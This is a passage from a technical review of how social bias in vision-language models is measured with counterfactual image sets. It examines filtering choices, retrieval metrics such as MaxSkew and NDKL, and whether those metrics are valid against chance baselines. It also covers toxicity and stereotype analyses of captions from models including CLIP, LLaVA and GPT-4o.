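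The gender threshold may have the opposite effect. It keeps a set only if CLIP recognises the gender of every person in it, which favours obvious signs such as beards and long hair. Models may react more strongly to people with these signs than to people in ordinary photographs whose gender is less obvious. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Regenerating failed images loses fewer sets than discarding them. For *Cultural Counterfactuals*, which places the same person in different settings, Howard and colleagues ran five rounds of filtering and regeneration and kept at least 98.4% of the sets for each type of setting. Their minimum CLIP similarities were also much higher: 0.75 between the finished image and the photograph of the setting, and 0.85 between the finished image and the picture of the person. But the 98.4% doesn't count the source images they had already filtered out with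 another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. That step removed 27.6% of the people and 69.4% of the settings that represented income levels. Most of the rejected settings were middle- or high-income ones, which the model tended to misclassify as poorer.

### Testing CLIP on images that CLIP chose

Howard and colleagues used CLIP to filter the images in SocialCounterfactuals, then tested CLIP and other models on them. This could hide bias in CLIP. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP's scores are spread evenly from 0.18 to 0.30 for pictures of male roofers and from 0.14 to 0.26 for pictures of female roofers, an average gap of 0.04. If the scores within a set are independent and the filter removes every set containing a score below 0.2, the remaining men average 0.25 and the remaining women 0.23, which halves the gap. The real effect is less direct, because the filter uses captions that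 name race and gender, while the bias test uses neutral ones such as "a construction worker".

Separate evidence indicates that CLIP's selections are biased. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined the use of CLIP to filter a large pool of web images and text, a common way to prepare training data. CLIP excluded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and was more likely to keep data about Western countries.

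Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may add bias from CLIP, but say that it made the images more accurate and that training on the sets also reduced bias in other models. They measured bias with MaxSkew, which is zero when no group is over-represented among the top search results. After training on the race and gender sets, MaxSkew fell from 0.98 to 0.79 in FLAVA and from 1.40 to 1.16 in ALIP, on occupations left out of the training. For real photographs, they report results only for CLIP, where MaxSkew fell from 0.269 to 0.219 on one collection and from 0.323 to 0.283 on another.

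This shows that the images contain something useful to models other than CLIP. It does not show that they measure CLIP's own bias correctly or rank CLIP fairly against other models, because images that are good for training can still be bad for measurement. For example, Le and colleagues found that even the images that annotators had matched to the wrong caption did no harm as training data.

The ranking of the six models does not show whether filtering with CLIP favoured CLIP. CLIP had one of the two lowest overall skews, as one would expect if it did, but the other was FLAVA, which had no part in the filtering. Howard and colleagues ran their main bias tests both before and after the last two filters, and the results were largely similar. The attribute filter therefore probably matters little here, but the comparison does not test the effect of the first CLIP filter, which removed 93% of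 the sets before both runs.

A better test is to filter the images with different models and compare the results. For *Cultural Counterfactuals*, Howard and colleagues gave a sample of 5,600 images to four more vision-language models. A panel of all five would have kept 97% of the source images that the original filter chose and 94.2% of the finished ones. The choice of filter seems to matter little for those images, although five models can make the same mistakes.

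### Checking with people and with other models

CausalFace relies much more on human judgement. Liang and colleagues, who made the original version, had one person pick 300 of the random starting faces, judging each by whether its six versions looked realistic and matched their intended groups. An algorithm then chose 100 of these for their varied face shapes. For the nine ratings per attribute, 2,214 people gave 123,000 answers on five-point scales. Perceived age, expression and gender followed the intended changes, and Hausladen and colleagues conclude from the ratings that the edits worked equally well across the groups.

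These ratings can confirm the intended changes and reveal unintended ones, but only in attributes that raters were asked about. If the Black versions of the faces looked older than the white versions, the age ratings would show it. Nobody rated brightness, so the ratings missed the small differences in brightness between groups.

Chen and colleagues used software for most of their checks on FOCUS. They compared versions of the same photograph and found an average pixel difference of 0.141 inside the face area and 0.022 outside it, with a median ratio of 8.16 between the two. These figures are better evidence that the edits are concentrated on the face than that the rest of the picture stayed the same, because the rest is much larger. If the face fills 5% of the picture, about three quarters of the total change lies outside it. An average of 0.022 could come from faint noise everywhere outside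 the face, which is probably harmless, or from a redrawn collar, which may not be.

GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, also labeled the race and gender of the person in a subset of the images. Its gender label matched the intended one every time, and both labels matched in 97.9% of cases. Since a model can recognize the attributes the editor was supposed to add, invisible edits are unlikely to explain a small difference within a set.

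Checking that an image shows the intended race or gender does not show that nothing else changed, and unwanted changes can raise the score. An editor that gives every woman earrings and make-up makes her gender easier to recognise. In SocialCounterfactuals, the football players are playing American football if they are white, Black or Latino, and soccer if they are Indian, Asian or Middle Eastern. CLIP could label them all correctly, but a researcher who compared their predicted salaries would partly be comparing two sports. In some pictures of barbers, the generator gave the intended race to the customer instead of the barber, and a check only for "an Indian person" could miss this too.

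Newer editors have the same problem. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three recent editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as making the person look like a doctor or a cleaner. None of the instructions mentioned skin, but two AI models rated the skin as lighter in 62% to 71% of the 5,040 results, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of white people. FLUX.2-dev scored 4.58 out of 5 for following the instructions but also changed perceived race the most, so a successful edit is weak evidence that nothing else changed.

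On 500 of the images, the AI judges gave FLUX.2-dev higher scores than human raters did: 4.63 versus 3.86 for following instructions, and 3.64 versus 3.22 on a skin-tone scale where 3 means no change. The humans also found significant differences in skin-tone change between racial groups, so the pattern is real, but their ratings would probably have produced a figure lower than 62% to 71%.

### The checks a sound set needs

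A manipulation check has to establish two things: that the edit changed the intended attribute, and that it left everything else alone. For a counterfactual set, that requires several steps:

- Publish the failure rate for every group in every scene, before and after filtering, and list the scenes that dropped out.
- Filter with a model that is not being tested, and run the bias test on an unfiltered sample as well.
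- Have people who do not know the intended labels rate the images for race, gender and age, and also for expression, attractiveness, clothing and setting. Niccoli and colleagues, for example, told their editor to "make the person pretty", and only ratings of attractiveness could show whether it did so equally for every group.
- Calculate the within-set difference for each of these other ratings. If the women smile 0.4 points more than the men on average, the set also tests how a model responds to smiling.
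- Make two versions of the same scene for the same group. Any difference in the model's answers to these two comes from the generator or from chance, and a difference between groups means little unless it is clearly larger.

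## Measuring bias in image embeddings and retrieval

The most common test for bias in a contrastive model's match scores imitates an image search. For each occupation in SocialCounterfactuals, Howard and colleagues pooled the images from all its sets and searched the pool with a query that leaves out race and gender, such as "a construction worker". The model ranked the images by how well they matched the query, and the researchers counted how many of the top K came from each group. To make the result depend less on wording, they wrote the query with each of their caption prefixes and averaged the text embeddings.

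K equals the number of groups, which is also the number of images in a set (12, 10 or 30, depending on the attributes). Every group has the same number of images in the pool, so a perfectly even result contains one image from each group.

### Skew and MaxSkew

The measure comes from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, introduced it to check whether LinkedIn's search for job candidates returned groups in the desired proportions. For one group a,

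Skew_a@K = ln(share of group a in the top K / desired share of group a)

The logarithm makes the scale symmetric, so a group with twice its desired share scores 0.69 and a group with half its desired share scores −0.69. In Geyik and colleagues' example, men are 40% of the qualified candidates but only 20 of the top 100, so their skew is ln(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.69. The paper prints −0.3, the base-10 logarithm. Skew is undefined for a group with no images in the top K, because zero has no logarithm.

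MaxSkew@K is the skew of the most over-represented group. Suppose that Indian men take 3 of the top 12 places in a search for doctors, and that no other group takes more. The desired share is 1/12, so

MaxSkew@12 = ln((3/12) / (1/12)) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

When K equals the number of groups, the score is the logarithm of the largest count. One search can therefore score only 0, 0.69, 1.10, 1.39 and so on, up to ln 12 ≈ 2.48. The score does not show which group has the most places or how the rest are divided. It is 1.10 if one group has three places and nine groups have one each, and also if four groups have three each and eight have none.

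### Six models from 2023 and earlier

Howard and colleagues tested CLIP, FLAVA, ALIP, SLIP, LaCLIP and OpenCLIP, and concluded that all six were significantly skewed. CLIP's MaxSkew for race and gender averaged 1.02 over the occupations held out for testing. FLAVA and LaCLIP had their highest scores for makeup artists.

When retrieving images of doctors, SLIP, OpenCLIP, LaCLIP and ALIP all returned far more men than women. OpenCLIP returned mostly Asian men, while the other three returned Indian men most often. CLIP returned slightly more women than men, but no Black women.

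These details are probably unstable. In Howard and colleagues' earlier version of the experiment, from 2023, SLIP favoured white male doctors instead of Indian ones. CLIP's gender skew was largest among images of Middle Eastern people in 2023 and among images of Indian people in 2024. The 2024 version used much the same method with new images, and a dozen places are too few to rank twelve groups reliably.

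### What a random ranking would score

A ranking that has nothing to do with race or gender does not usually have a MaxSkew of 0, although *SANER* (2024), a paper on reducing bias in CLIP, describes 0 as the ideal, and Howard and colleagues interpret their scores the same way. The chance level below was calculated for this report from the definition of MaxSkew.

Suppose that each of the top 12 images is equally likely to come from any of the 12 groups. The probability of getting exactly one from each is 12! / 12¹², or about 1 in 18,600. Counting the other ways to distribute 12 images among 12 groups gives these probabilities:

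| Largest count for any group | MaxSkew@12 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 31.3% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 52.4% |
| 4 | 1.39 | 14.0% |
| 5 or more | 1.61 or more | 2.3% |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives an average of 1.02, which is also CLIP's score. The same calculation gives 0.98 for 10 draws from 10 groups and about 1.23 for 30 draws from 30 groups.

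| Attributes | Random ranking | CLIP | FLAVA | ALIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Physical characteristic and gender | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| Physical characteristic and race | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.55 |

CLIP and FLAVA score at or below chance in every row, so their scores are not evidence of bias. ALIP scores 0.3 to 0.4 above chance, which is too far to be explained by random variation, since the average for random rankings over a few dozen occupations would usually fall within about 0.05 of its expected value.

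The absence of Black women from the doctor images CLIP retrieved is also weak evidence of bias. Twelve random draws have a 35% chance of missing any particular group, and on average they miss about four of the 12 groups.

The random figures apply to a large pool of images. If an occupation has only 10 sets, the chance level for race and gender falls to 0.97. If it has only two sets, no group can take more than two places, so the score cannot exceed 0.69 however biased the model is.

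### Why a chance score does not clear CLIP

The images in a pool come in sets that share a scene, so they are not independent draws. If a model responds only to the scene and ranks one building site highest, all 12 versions of that picture take the top 12 places, and the score is 0. A model unaffected by race and gender could therefore score anywhere from 0 to about 1.02, depending on how closely it groups the versions of a scene.

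CLIP and FLAVA probably retrieved whole sets for several occupations, because both scored exactly 0 on them, which random draws would almost never produce. A pool containing only one set would also produce a 0, but it would do so for every model. SLIP never scored 0, so every pool must have contained more than one set. If CLIP did retrieve whole sets, its average of 1.02 could combine some occupations where the ranking depends on the scene with others where CLIP favours a group.

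Each published score therefore needs its own baseline. A researcher can keep the model's ranking, randomly shuffle the group labels among the images within each set, and recalculate MaxSkew. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what the model would score if race and gender made no difference. The labels have to stay within their sets, because shuffling them across the whole pool would ignore which images share a scene and bring the baseline back to about 1.02 for every model.

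*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) lists 13 properties that a fairness measure might be expected to have. One is that random rankings should, on average, receive the score that counts as perfectly fair. The paper does not examine MaxSkew, but MaxSkew lacks this property because its perfectly fair score is zero, it can never be negative, and chance almost always pushes it above zero. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds that chance similarly inflates many common summaries of the differences between groups, especially when the groups are small.

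The number of groups and the choice of K also change the score expected by chance, so scores from different tests are hard to compare. In a small trial, Howard and colleagues varied race, gender and physical characteristic together, which makes 60 groups, and measured a MaxSkew@60 of 0.693. Pairs of attributes scored 0.567 to 0.59 on the same images, and Howard and colleagues interpreted the higher score as a sign of greater bias. But with a large pool, 60 random draws give an average MaxSkew of about 1.35 when there are 60 groups and about 0.54 when there are 12, so the increase could come entirely from counting more groups.

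A large K mostly solves this problem. With two equal groups and K = 1,000, the chance level is only about 0.025.

### Measures that give clearer evidence

Howard and colleagues also report two other measures for all six models. One is Bias@K, the share of men in the top K minus the share of women. Random rankings average 0 on this measure because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The other is NDKL, which Geyik and colleagues proposed alongside MaxSkew. At every rank i, it compares the groups' shares of the top i images with their desired shares, using

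KL = Σ (actual share) × ln(actual share / desired share)

where the sum runs over the groups. It then averages these values over all the ranks, giving rank i a weight of 1 / log₂(i + 1) so that the first results count most. Howard and colleagues went down to rank 144 and noted that every model was well above the ideal of 0. But no model could have reached 0, because the first image always belongs to just one group. With 12 groups, the lowest possible score is about 0.22, and random rankings average about 0.35.

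| Model | NDKL | Men's share minus women's |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.35 | 0 |
| CLIP | 0.34 | −0.12 |
| FLAVA | 0.34 | −0.02 |
| ALIP | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| SLIP | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| LaCLIP | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The "random ranking" row is again calculated from the definitions, and the other rows are averages over occupations for the race and gender sets. CLIP and FLAVA are close to chance on NDKL, as they were on MaxSkew, and the other four models are far above it.

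The last column is the study's best evidence of bias. OpenCLIP's value of 0.50 means that, on average, 9 of its top 12 images showed men. If the rankings were random, an average over about 150 occupations would rarely be more than 0.05 from zero, so CLIP's much smaller lean towards women is probably real too. ALIP was almost even on average but favoured men among doctors, so it presumably favoured women in other occupations.

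None of these measures makes full use of the matched images. Because the search pools every set for an occupation, the top 12 may include a man on one building site and a woman on another. The difference in match scores within each set would measure bias more directly, because its chance level is zero and the effect of the scene mostly cancels out. The retrieval test still shows what someone using the model as a search engine would see.

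### Matching a face to a trait

Match scores differ between demographic groups even when the prompt doesn't mention an occupation. When Hausladen and colleagues compared the faces in CausalFace with neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", CLIP gave significantly higher scores to Asian women than to any other group, and significantly lower scores to Black men. A group that matches "person" well also tends to match both "friendly person" and "dishonest person" well.

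This carries over to retrieval. Hausladen and colleagues report a MaxSkew@1000 of 0.69 for race and 0.13 for gender in CausalFace. For race, Asian faces made up about twice their share of the top 1,000. Both values are well above what independent random draws would give, though the chance level is uncertain because each artificial person appears in 30 similar images.

Their remedy is to measure how much a trait word changes the score:

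Δcos = cos(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person")

They averaged this over four sentence templates and over several adjectives for each trait. An example with invented numbers shows why the subtraction matters:

| | "a friendly person" | "a person" | Δcos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.003 |
| Face B | 0.238 | 0.231 | 0.007 |

Face A would come first in a search for friendly people, but adding "friendly" raises the score of face B more.

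The adjectives come from two theories in social psychology about how people judge strangers. The stereotype content model has two dimensions, warmth (with words such as "friendly" and "sincere") and competence (such as "intelligent" and "skilled"). The ABC model has three dimensions, each with two ends: agency ("powerful" or "powerless"), beliefs ("modern" or "traditional") and communion ("trustworthy" or "threatening"). Together, the two models give eight scores for each face. Using these adjectives is better than picking words by intuition, although psychologists validated them for people, not for CLIP.

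### What changes CLIP's scores most

Hausladen and colleagues then asked which features of a face matter most. They picked pairs of images that differed in only one feature, such as race, smile or lighting, and recorded the absolute difference in Δcos. They did this 1,000 times for each of the eight scores, which gave 8,000 values per feature.

Changing the smile affected the scores more than changing the age. Changing the lighting affected them about as much as changing the age, with no significant difference (p = 0.06). The scores differed most between artificial people of the same race and gender.

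How smiling compares with age depends on how much the image generator changed each one. Going from a frown to a grin may be a bigger change than going from 40 to 60. The p-values also deserve little weight, because the tests treat the 8,000 values as independent although they come from only 100 starting faces. Drawing more pairs would also make any real difference look more significant. Even with these limits, smiling and lighting can confound a comparison between groups, just as the setting can.

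Group differences can still matter despite the large differences between individuals. Individual differences mostly cancel out in an average over 100 faces, while a consistent difference between groups remains. In any single comparison, though, two faces may get different scores for reasons unrelated to race or gender.

A change in Δcos can also reflect how well a picture matches any description of a person, rather than a judgment about the person shown. Hausladen and colleagues call this legibility. When they varied the lighting, CLIP's scores for opposite traits rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.93. For example, an evenly lit face matched both "powerful" and "powerless" better than a face lit from below. When they varied smiling, the scores for the two ends of agency moved in opposite directions (−0.99), which looks much more like a judgment about the person. The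 scores for the two ends of communion did so less consistently (−0.54), and those for the two ends of beliefs rose together (0.90).

Hausladen and colleagues found that CLIP's text embeddings of opposite adjectives were not significantly further apart than those of adjectives with similar meanings. A higher score for "trustworthy" therefore means little until a researcher has also checked "untrustworthy".

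### The extreme scores for Black women

As faces went from frowning to smiling, scores for warmth, competence, positive communion and conservative beliefs rose more steeply for Black women than for any other group. Black women had the lowest competence score of the six groups when frowning and the highest when smiling. Their competence score also fell most steeply with age. White women's fell too, while men's stayed roughly level.

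Averaging over all expressions would have hidden much of this, because the low scores for frowning faces partly cancel out the high scores for smiling ones. This is a good reason to vary expression along with race and gender.

The meaning of this pattern is less clear. Frowning Black women had the lowest scores on seven of the eight dimensions, including negative communion, which covers "threatening" and "unfriendly". If a learned stereotype of angry Black women alone explained CLIP's results, that score should have been high. All eight scores subtract the same neutral score, so a face that matches "a person" unusually well will score low on every dimension. Differences in how well the faces match "a person" could explain part of the result, as could the small differences in brightness between the groups.

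Other results also fit poorly with a simple stereotype. More smiling lowered the negative communion scores of men, as one would expect, but raised those of Asian and Black women. Hausladen and colleagues tested only one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, which OpenAI released in 2021, and they warn against assuming that other models behave the same way.

### Newer models, and scores that share a name

Researchers have since tested newer image encoders, but often on ordinary photographs instead of matched sets. Hirota and colleagues included two contrastive models, SigLIP and CoCa, in their 2025 study of background effects. Slightly blurring the backgrounds drastically changed SigLIP's top ten images for "a photo of an unkind person". In contrastive models, altering a feature of the scene tended to change the bias score more when that feature was more closely tied to gender, with a correlation of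 0.54. A matched set should remove much of this effect, so it would be worth testing SigLIP on one.

Papers also use "skew" for different quantities. *From Global to Local* (2025) keeps Geyik and colleagues' formula and averages it over many descriptions. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) takes the absolute value of each logarithm first, so the score can come from a badly under-represented group as well as an over-represented one. If one of two equal groups has 20 of the top 100 places, the original formula gives ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 and the absolute version gives 0.92.

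*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), which studies multilingual models, uses the name "Max Skew" for a different measure, the relative difference between the groups' average match scores. If men average 0.24 and women 0.23, the result is 0.01 / 0.23 ≈ 0.04. Even a small difference in match scores can decide who fills the top results if most of the images score close together, though 0.04 could look tiny beside another paper's 1.02.

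Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) reused SocialCounterfactuals in *Pruning the Paradox* to investigate which parts of CLIP produce the skew. Each layer of CLIP's image network contains several attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights. Madasu and colleagues switched off the heads that consistently responded to a single concept, such as locations or colours. MaxSkew for gender fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP but rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in the ViT-B/16 version.

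These numbers cannot be on the original scale, because with two equal groups MaxSkew cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. They may have been multiplied by 100, but Madasu and colleagues do not explain the scale. Switching off the heads also made CLIP less accurate at recognising objects. A damaged model ranks images more randomly, which could lower its skew without removing any particular bias. Madasu and colleagues switched off random heads as a control when they measured accuracy, but they report no such control for bias.

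*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) looks for the relevant heads more directly. It ranks heads by how sensitive they are to demographic attributes, then tests the ranking by replacing a head's output with its average. If a few heads account for most of the sensitivity, researchers could check whether those heads respond to the person's face or to something else the image generator changed.

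## Measuring bias in captions and answers

A generative vision-language model outputs text, which researchers have to turn into a number before they can calculate a within-set difference. Open prompts such as "Describe this image" are closer to ordinary use than questions with two permitted answers, but the responses are harder to score. The same model can look biased in one prompt format and unbiased in another.

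### Stories about the same scene

Fraser and Kiritchenko tried both formats on PAIRS with four models: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4. For open text, they used the 10 crime-related scenes. Their six prompts asked for a description, a story, a character's backstory, two kinds of self-description in the voice of the person shown, and five keywords for how Americans see such people. Each model answered every prompt three times, which gives

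40 images × 6 prompts × 3 runs = 720 texts per model.

They then looked for frequent words that a model used at notably different rates for the four groups.

One scene shows a person in an orange prison jumpsuit. Words about crime or prison were distinctive of the Black man in all four models, of the white man in three, of the Black woman in two and of the white woman in none. mPLUG-Owl had the white woman say that the suit made her feel like a hard worker. When a Black person held a baseball bat or wore a ski mask, it also described guns that were not in the pictures. Among the people in ski masks, however, miniGPT-4 described only the white man as a criminal.

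Fraser and Kiritchenko found clear bias against Black men or Black women in three of the ten scenes. Comparing so many words will turn up some differences by chance, and each group has only one image per scene. The jumpsuit result is more convincing because it appeared in all four models, but they received the same four images, so an odd detail in one image could have affected them all.

### Fifty-seven million responses

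A much larger study used similar prompts on SocialCounterfactuals. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, gave every image in the set to five open models. Three of the five main prompts came from PAIRS: describe the image, write a backstory, and pretend to be this person. The other two asked for five keywords describing the person's "characteristics" or "personality traits". No prompt mentioned race, gender or body type. With three responses each, this came to

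170,832 images × 5 models × 5 prompts × 3 responses = 12,812,400 responses.

Extra prompts, numerical ratings and tests of possible remedies brought the total to about 57 million.

Nobody can read that many texts, so Howard and colleagues scored them with Perspective, an online classifier that estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic. For each counterfactual set, they calculated

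MaxToxicity = highest toxicity score in the set − lowest toxicity score in the set.

The table gives the average and, after the slash, the 90th percentile, which one set in ten exceeds. All figures are for the "characteristics" prompt. GPT-4o, the only commercial model, received a sample of 26,000 images.

| Model | Race and gender (12 images) | Physical characteristic and gender (10 images) | Physical characteristic and race (30 images) |
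|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.40 | 0.31 / 0.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.21 / 0.42 | 0.26 / 0.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.43 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.13 / 0.23 | 0.17 / 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.37 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.14 / 0.30 | 0.19 / 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.25 |

Like MaxSkew, MaxToxicity has the flaw that chance pushes it above zero. The open models choose their words partly at random, so even 12 copies of one image would get 12 different toxicity scores. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also grows with the number of images. If the scores followed a bell curve, the expected gap would be about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 images and 4.1 for 30, or a third more. For the open models, the averages in the last column are 24% to 36% above those in the middle column, so set size could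 explain the whole increase. Differences among the three responses to each image could supply a baseline, because they can't come from the person shown.

Which groups score highest is better evidence, because chance would give each group an equal share. Among the most toxic responses, 40% to 50% were about Black people, who appear in 17% of the race and gender images. People meant to look obese accounted for 60% to 80%, when an equal share would be 20%.

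### What the scores pick up

Some of the gap for Black people may come from Perspective. Three of the researchers labelled 50 responses as offensive or not, and Perspective's labels matched theirs almost perfectly. They then labelled 50 responses that mentioned the person was Black. Agreement among the three researchers was 0.86, where 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.72 when Perspective was added as a fourth rater. Perspective had flagged, for example, a harmless sentence about a Black policewoman with a gun in her holster. Since models often mention that someone is Black but rarely that someone is white, a classifier that rates text as more offensive when it contains the word "Black" will produce a racial gap even if the descriptions are otherwise equally polite. Researchers could test for this by deleting the racial terms and scoring the texts again.

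Howard and colleagues also used measures that do not depend on Perspective. They counted competence-related words, using a dictionary from social psychology, and divided by response length. Across the models, responses about people meant to look old or obese had the lowest rates of these words. Among the race and gender groups, the rates were lower for Asian, Middle Eastern, Indian and Latino people.

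To find stereotypes, they gave each word w a score for each group:

s(w) = log₂(rate of w in texts about the group / rate of w in texts about all other groups)

The researchers kept words with a score of at least 1, meaning the model used them at least twice as often for that group. GPT-4 then picked out the words that could express a stereotype. For Black men, the lists included "rapper", "basketball" and "jail", and for Black women "sassy" and "bossy". When people labelled 300 of the words, they agreed with 82% of GPT-4's choices, but GPT-4 had found only 29% of the words they considered stereotypical or offensive. The lists therefore probably understate the problem.

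Numerical ratings showed much less bias, so a model that avoids racial stereotypes in a rating can still use them in a story. When asked to rate a worker's performance or a candidate's first impression from 1 to 10, the models mostly gave similar numbers to every group. The main exception was again people meant to look obese, who received lower ratings.

### Why the average is not enough

Most of the responses were harmless, but a few were insulting. In one set of bartenders, BakLLaVA's keywords for the Indian man included "disgusting" and "creepy", while the men of other races got positive keywords. The person pictured would notice such an answer, even though it barely changes an average over thousands of sets.

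Small studies will usually miss rare outputs. If a model writes something abusive about one group in 1 of every 10,000 responses, the 720 texts per model from PAIRS have a 93% chance of containing none. A sample of a million would contain about 100. This is the best argument for generating so many responses, and why Howard and colleagues reported the 90th percentile. But the 90th percentile can't capture outputs that occur once in 10,000 responses. Measuring those requires counting the responses above a fixed threshold for each group.

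### Is it the image or the language model?

Within a set, the prompt stays the same, so any consistent difference in output must start with the image. But the stereotype itself may come from the language model inside the system, after the system identifies who is in the picture. To test this, Howard and colleagues gave the original language models a sentence such as "You are looking at a picture of a Black female doctor" in place of each image and asked for the same five keywords.

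Each vision-language model's MaxToxicity scores correlated with those of its language model, with coefficients from 0.50 for LLaVA-Gemma to 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Most of the vision-language models scored higher than their language models. For sets that vary physical characteristic and gender, the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity was 0.16 higher for LLaVA-1.5 13B and 0.14 higher for BakLLaVA, but 0.02 lower for LLaVA-Gemma.

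This suggests that much of the problem comes from the language model. It does not show how much the images add, because the sentence states the person's race or body type, while with a picture the model has to infer it and may not mention it. The two tests also use different models, since LLaVA-style systems are usually trained further on conversations about images. A fairer comparison would give the finished vision-language model the sentence and a blank picture.

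### Asking the model not to stereotype

Howard and colleagues also tried adding one of five instructions to the prompt. The most effective told the model not to base its judgement on race, gender, age, body type or other physical characteristics. For sets that vary physical characteristic and gender, it changed the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity as follows:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
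|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.30 | 0.38 |

LLaVA-Gemma, the smallest model, may have been bad at following two instructions at once. A different instruction, that people should not be judged on such characteristics, helped BakLLaVA more. But on the race and gender sets, with the same request for keywords, that instruction changed nothing for some models and made others slightly worse. A developer would have to test the wording on each model and each task.

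### Captions from newer models

In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) used real photographs to test captions from six open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They searched each caption for gendered words and compared the error rates for men and women. On COCO photographs, the two rates never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points, and for Qwen3-VL they differed by 0.2 points.

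These captions look almost unbiased, partly because a caption with no gendered word counts as correct, so a model that calls everyone "a person" makes no errors. The test also checks only gendered words, so it would not detect bias in a model that describes the men as confident and the women as attractive.

The same models differed much more when Xiang and colleagues made them choose a pronoun. Given a photograph of a doctor with a patient and the words "The doctor and", each model assigned probabilities to "his" and "her". MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 45 percentage points higher for women than for men. Phi-3.5-vision's was 36 points higher for men, although its COCO captions showed a gap of only 0.1. Qwen3-VL had a gap of 3.6 points.

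Earlier examples in the prompt also affect measured bias. In a version of the pronoun test with one person per picture, MiniCPM-o's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. When eight examples of women came first, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. A bias score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. None of these photographs come in matched sets, so differences in setting may also contribute to the gaps.

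### Choosing between two occupations

Fraser and Kiritchenko used direct questions for the rest of their PAIRS experiments. Each workplace question paired a job mostly done by men in the United States with one mostly done by women, such as "doctor or nurse". An answer scored +1 if it named the male-dominated job, −1 if it named the female-dominated job and 0 otherwise, including for refusals. With this scoring, the gap between men and women was significant in all four models.

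For the everyday scenes, the models answered five questions about social status, such as whether the person was wealthy or poor. Three of the four models gave white people higher status, and the difference was significant for mPLUG-Owl and InstructBLIP. The clearest difference was on whether the person lived in the inner city or the suburbs. All four models placed white people in the suburbs more often. Questions about education and about who was the boss gave small and mixed differences, so the overall score depends on which questions are included.

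When the models had to choose between words such as "skier" and "robber" for the crime-related scenes, their answers showed no significant racial difference. In open-ended text about the same scenes, however, they wrote about prisoners and imaginary guns. A model that shows no significant bias on direct questions may therefore still show bias in stories. With only 10 scenes, the test could also have missed a modest difference in the answers.

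Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test of the occupation question, *GenderBias-VL*, with 34,581 pairs of questions covering 177 occupations. They generated a picture of a worker with Stable Diffusion XL and used InstructPix2Pix to change the person's gender. They then asked a model for the person's occupation and offered two options, the correct one and a similar job that the other gender dominates. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option instead of reading its answer.

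For each occupation, the bias is the average probability of the correct job for the male version minus that for the female version. For a pair of occupations, it is

B = ½ × (bias of the male-dominated job − bias of the female-dominated job)

Suppose a model assigns "pilot" a probability of 0.90 when a picture of a pilot shows a man and 0.80 when it shows a woman. For pictures of flight attendants, the probability of "flight attendant" is 0.60 for men and 0.90 for women. The biases, calculated as the probability for men minus that for women, are 0.10 and −0.30. Their mean absolute value is B = ½ × (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.20.

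Only one picture in each pair has been edited. This would be a serious flaw if it were always the picture of the woman, but some pairs start with a picture of a man and others with a picture of a woman. If editing lowers the probability of the correct answer by the same amount each time, the effect cancels out as long as there are equal numbers of both kinds of pair.

Across 15 open models, changing the person's gender shifted the probability by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The shift was far larger for some pairs of occupations, such as dentist and dental hygienist, where it was 37 points in InternLM-XComposer2. An occupation's bias also tended to follow the share of men and women in that job in the United States, with an average correlation of 0.68.

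Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable. Part of this pattern comes from weak models getting low bias scores because they fail the test. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B changed by 96 percentage points, which means it nearly always picked the same letter. Its bias score of 1.9 points is therefore weak evidence of how it associates gender with jobs. mPLUG-Owl2, whose accuracy changed by only 9 points, had a bias score of 6.5.

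The design also makes it easier to separate the effect of the image from the effect of words. In one version, the question says "the person" and only the picture changes, while in another a grey shape covers the person and only the word for their gender changes. The two versions produced similar biases for the same occupations (average correlation 0.77). The correlation with biases in the CLIP models that supply the image networks was only 0.26. These results fit the idea that the stereotypes are mostly in the language model, and the low correlation with CLIP means that its bias score is a poor guide to the bias of a generative model built on it.

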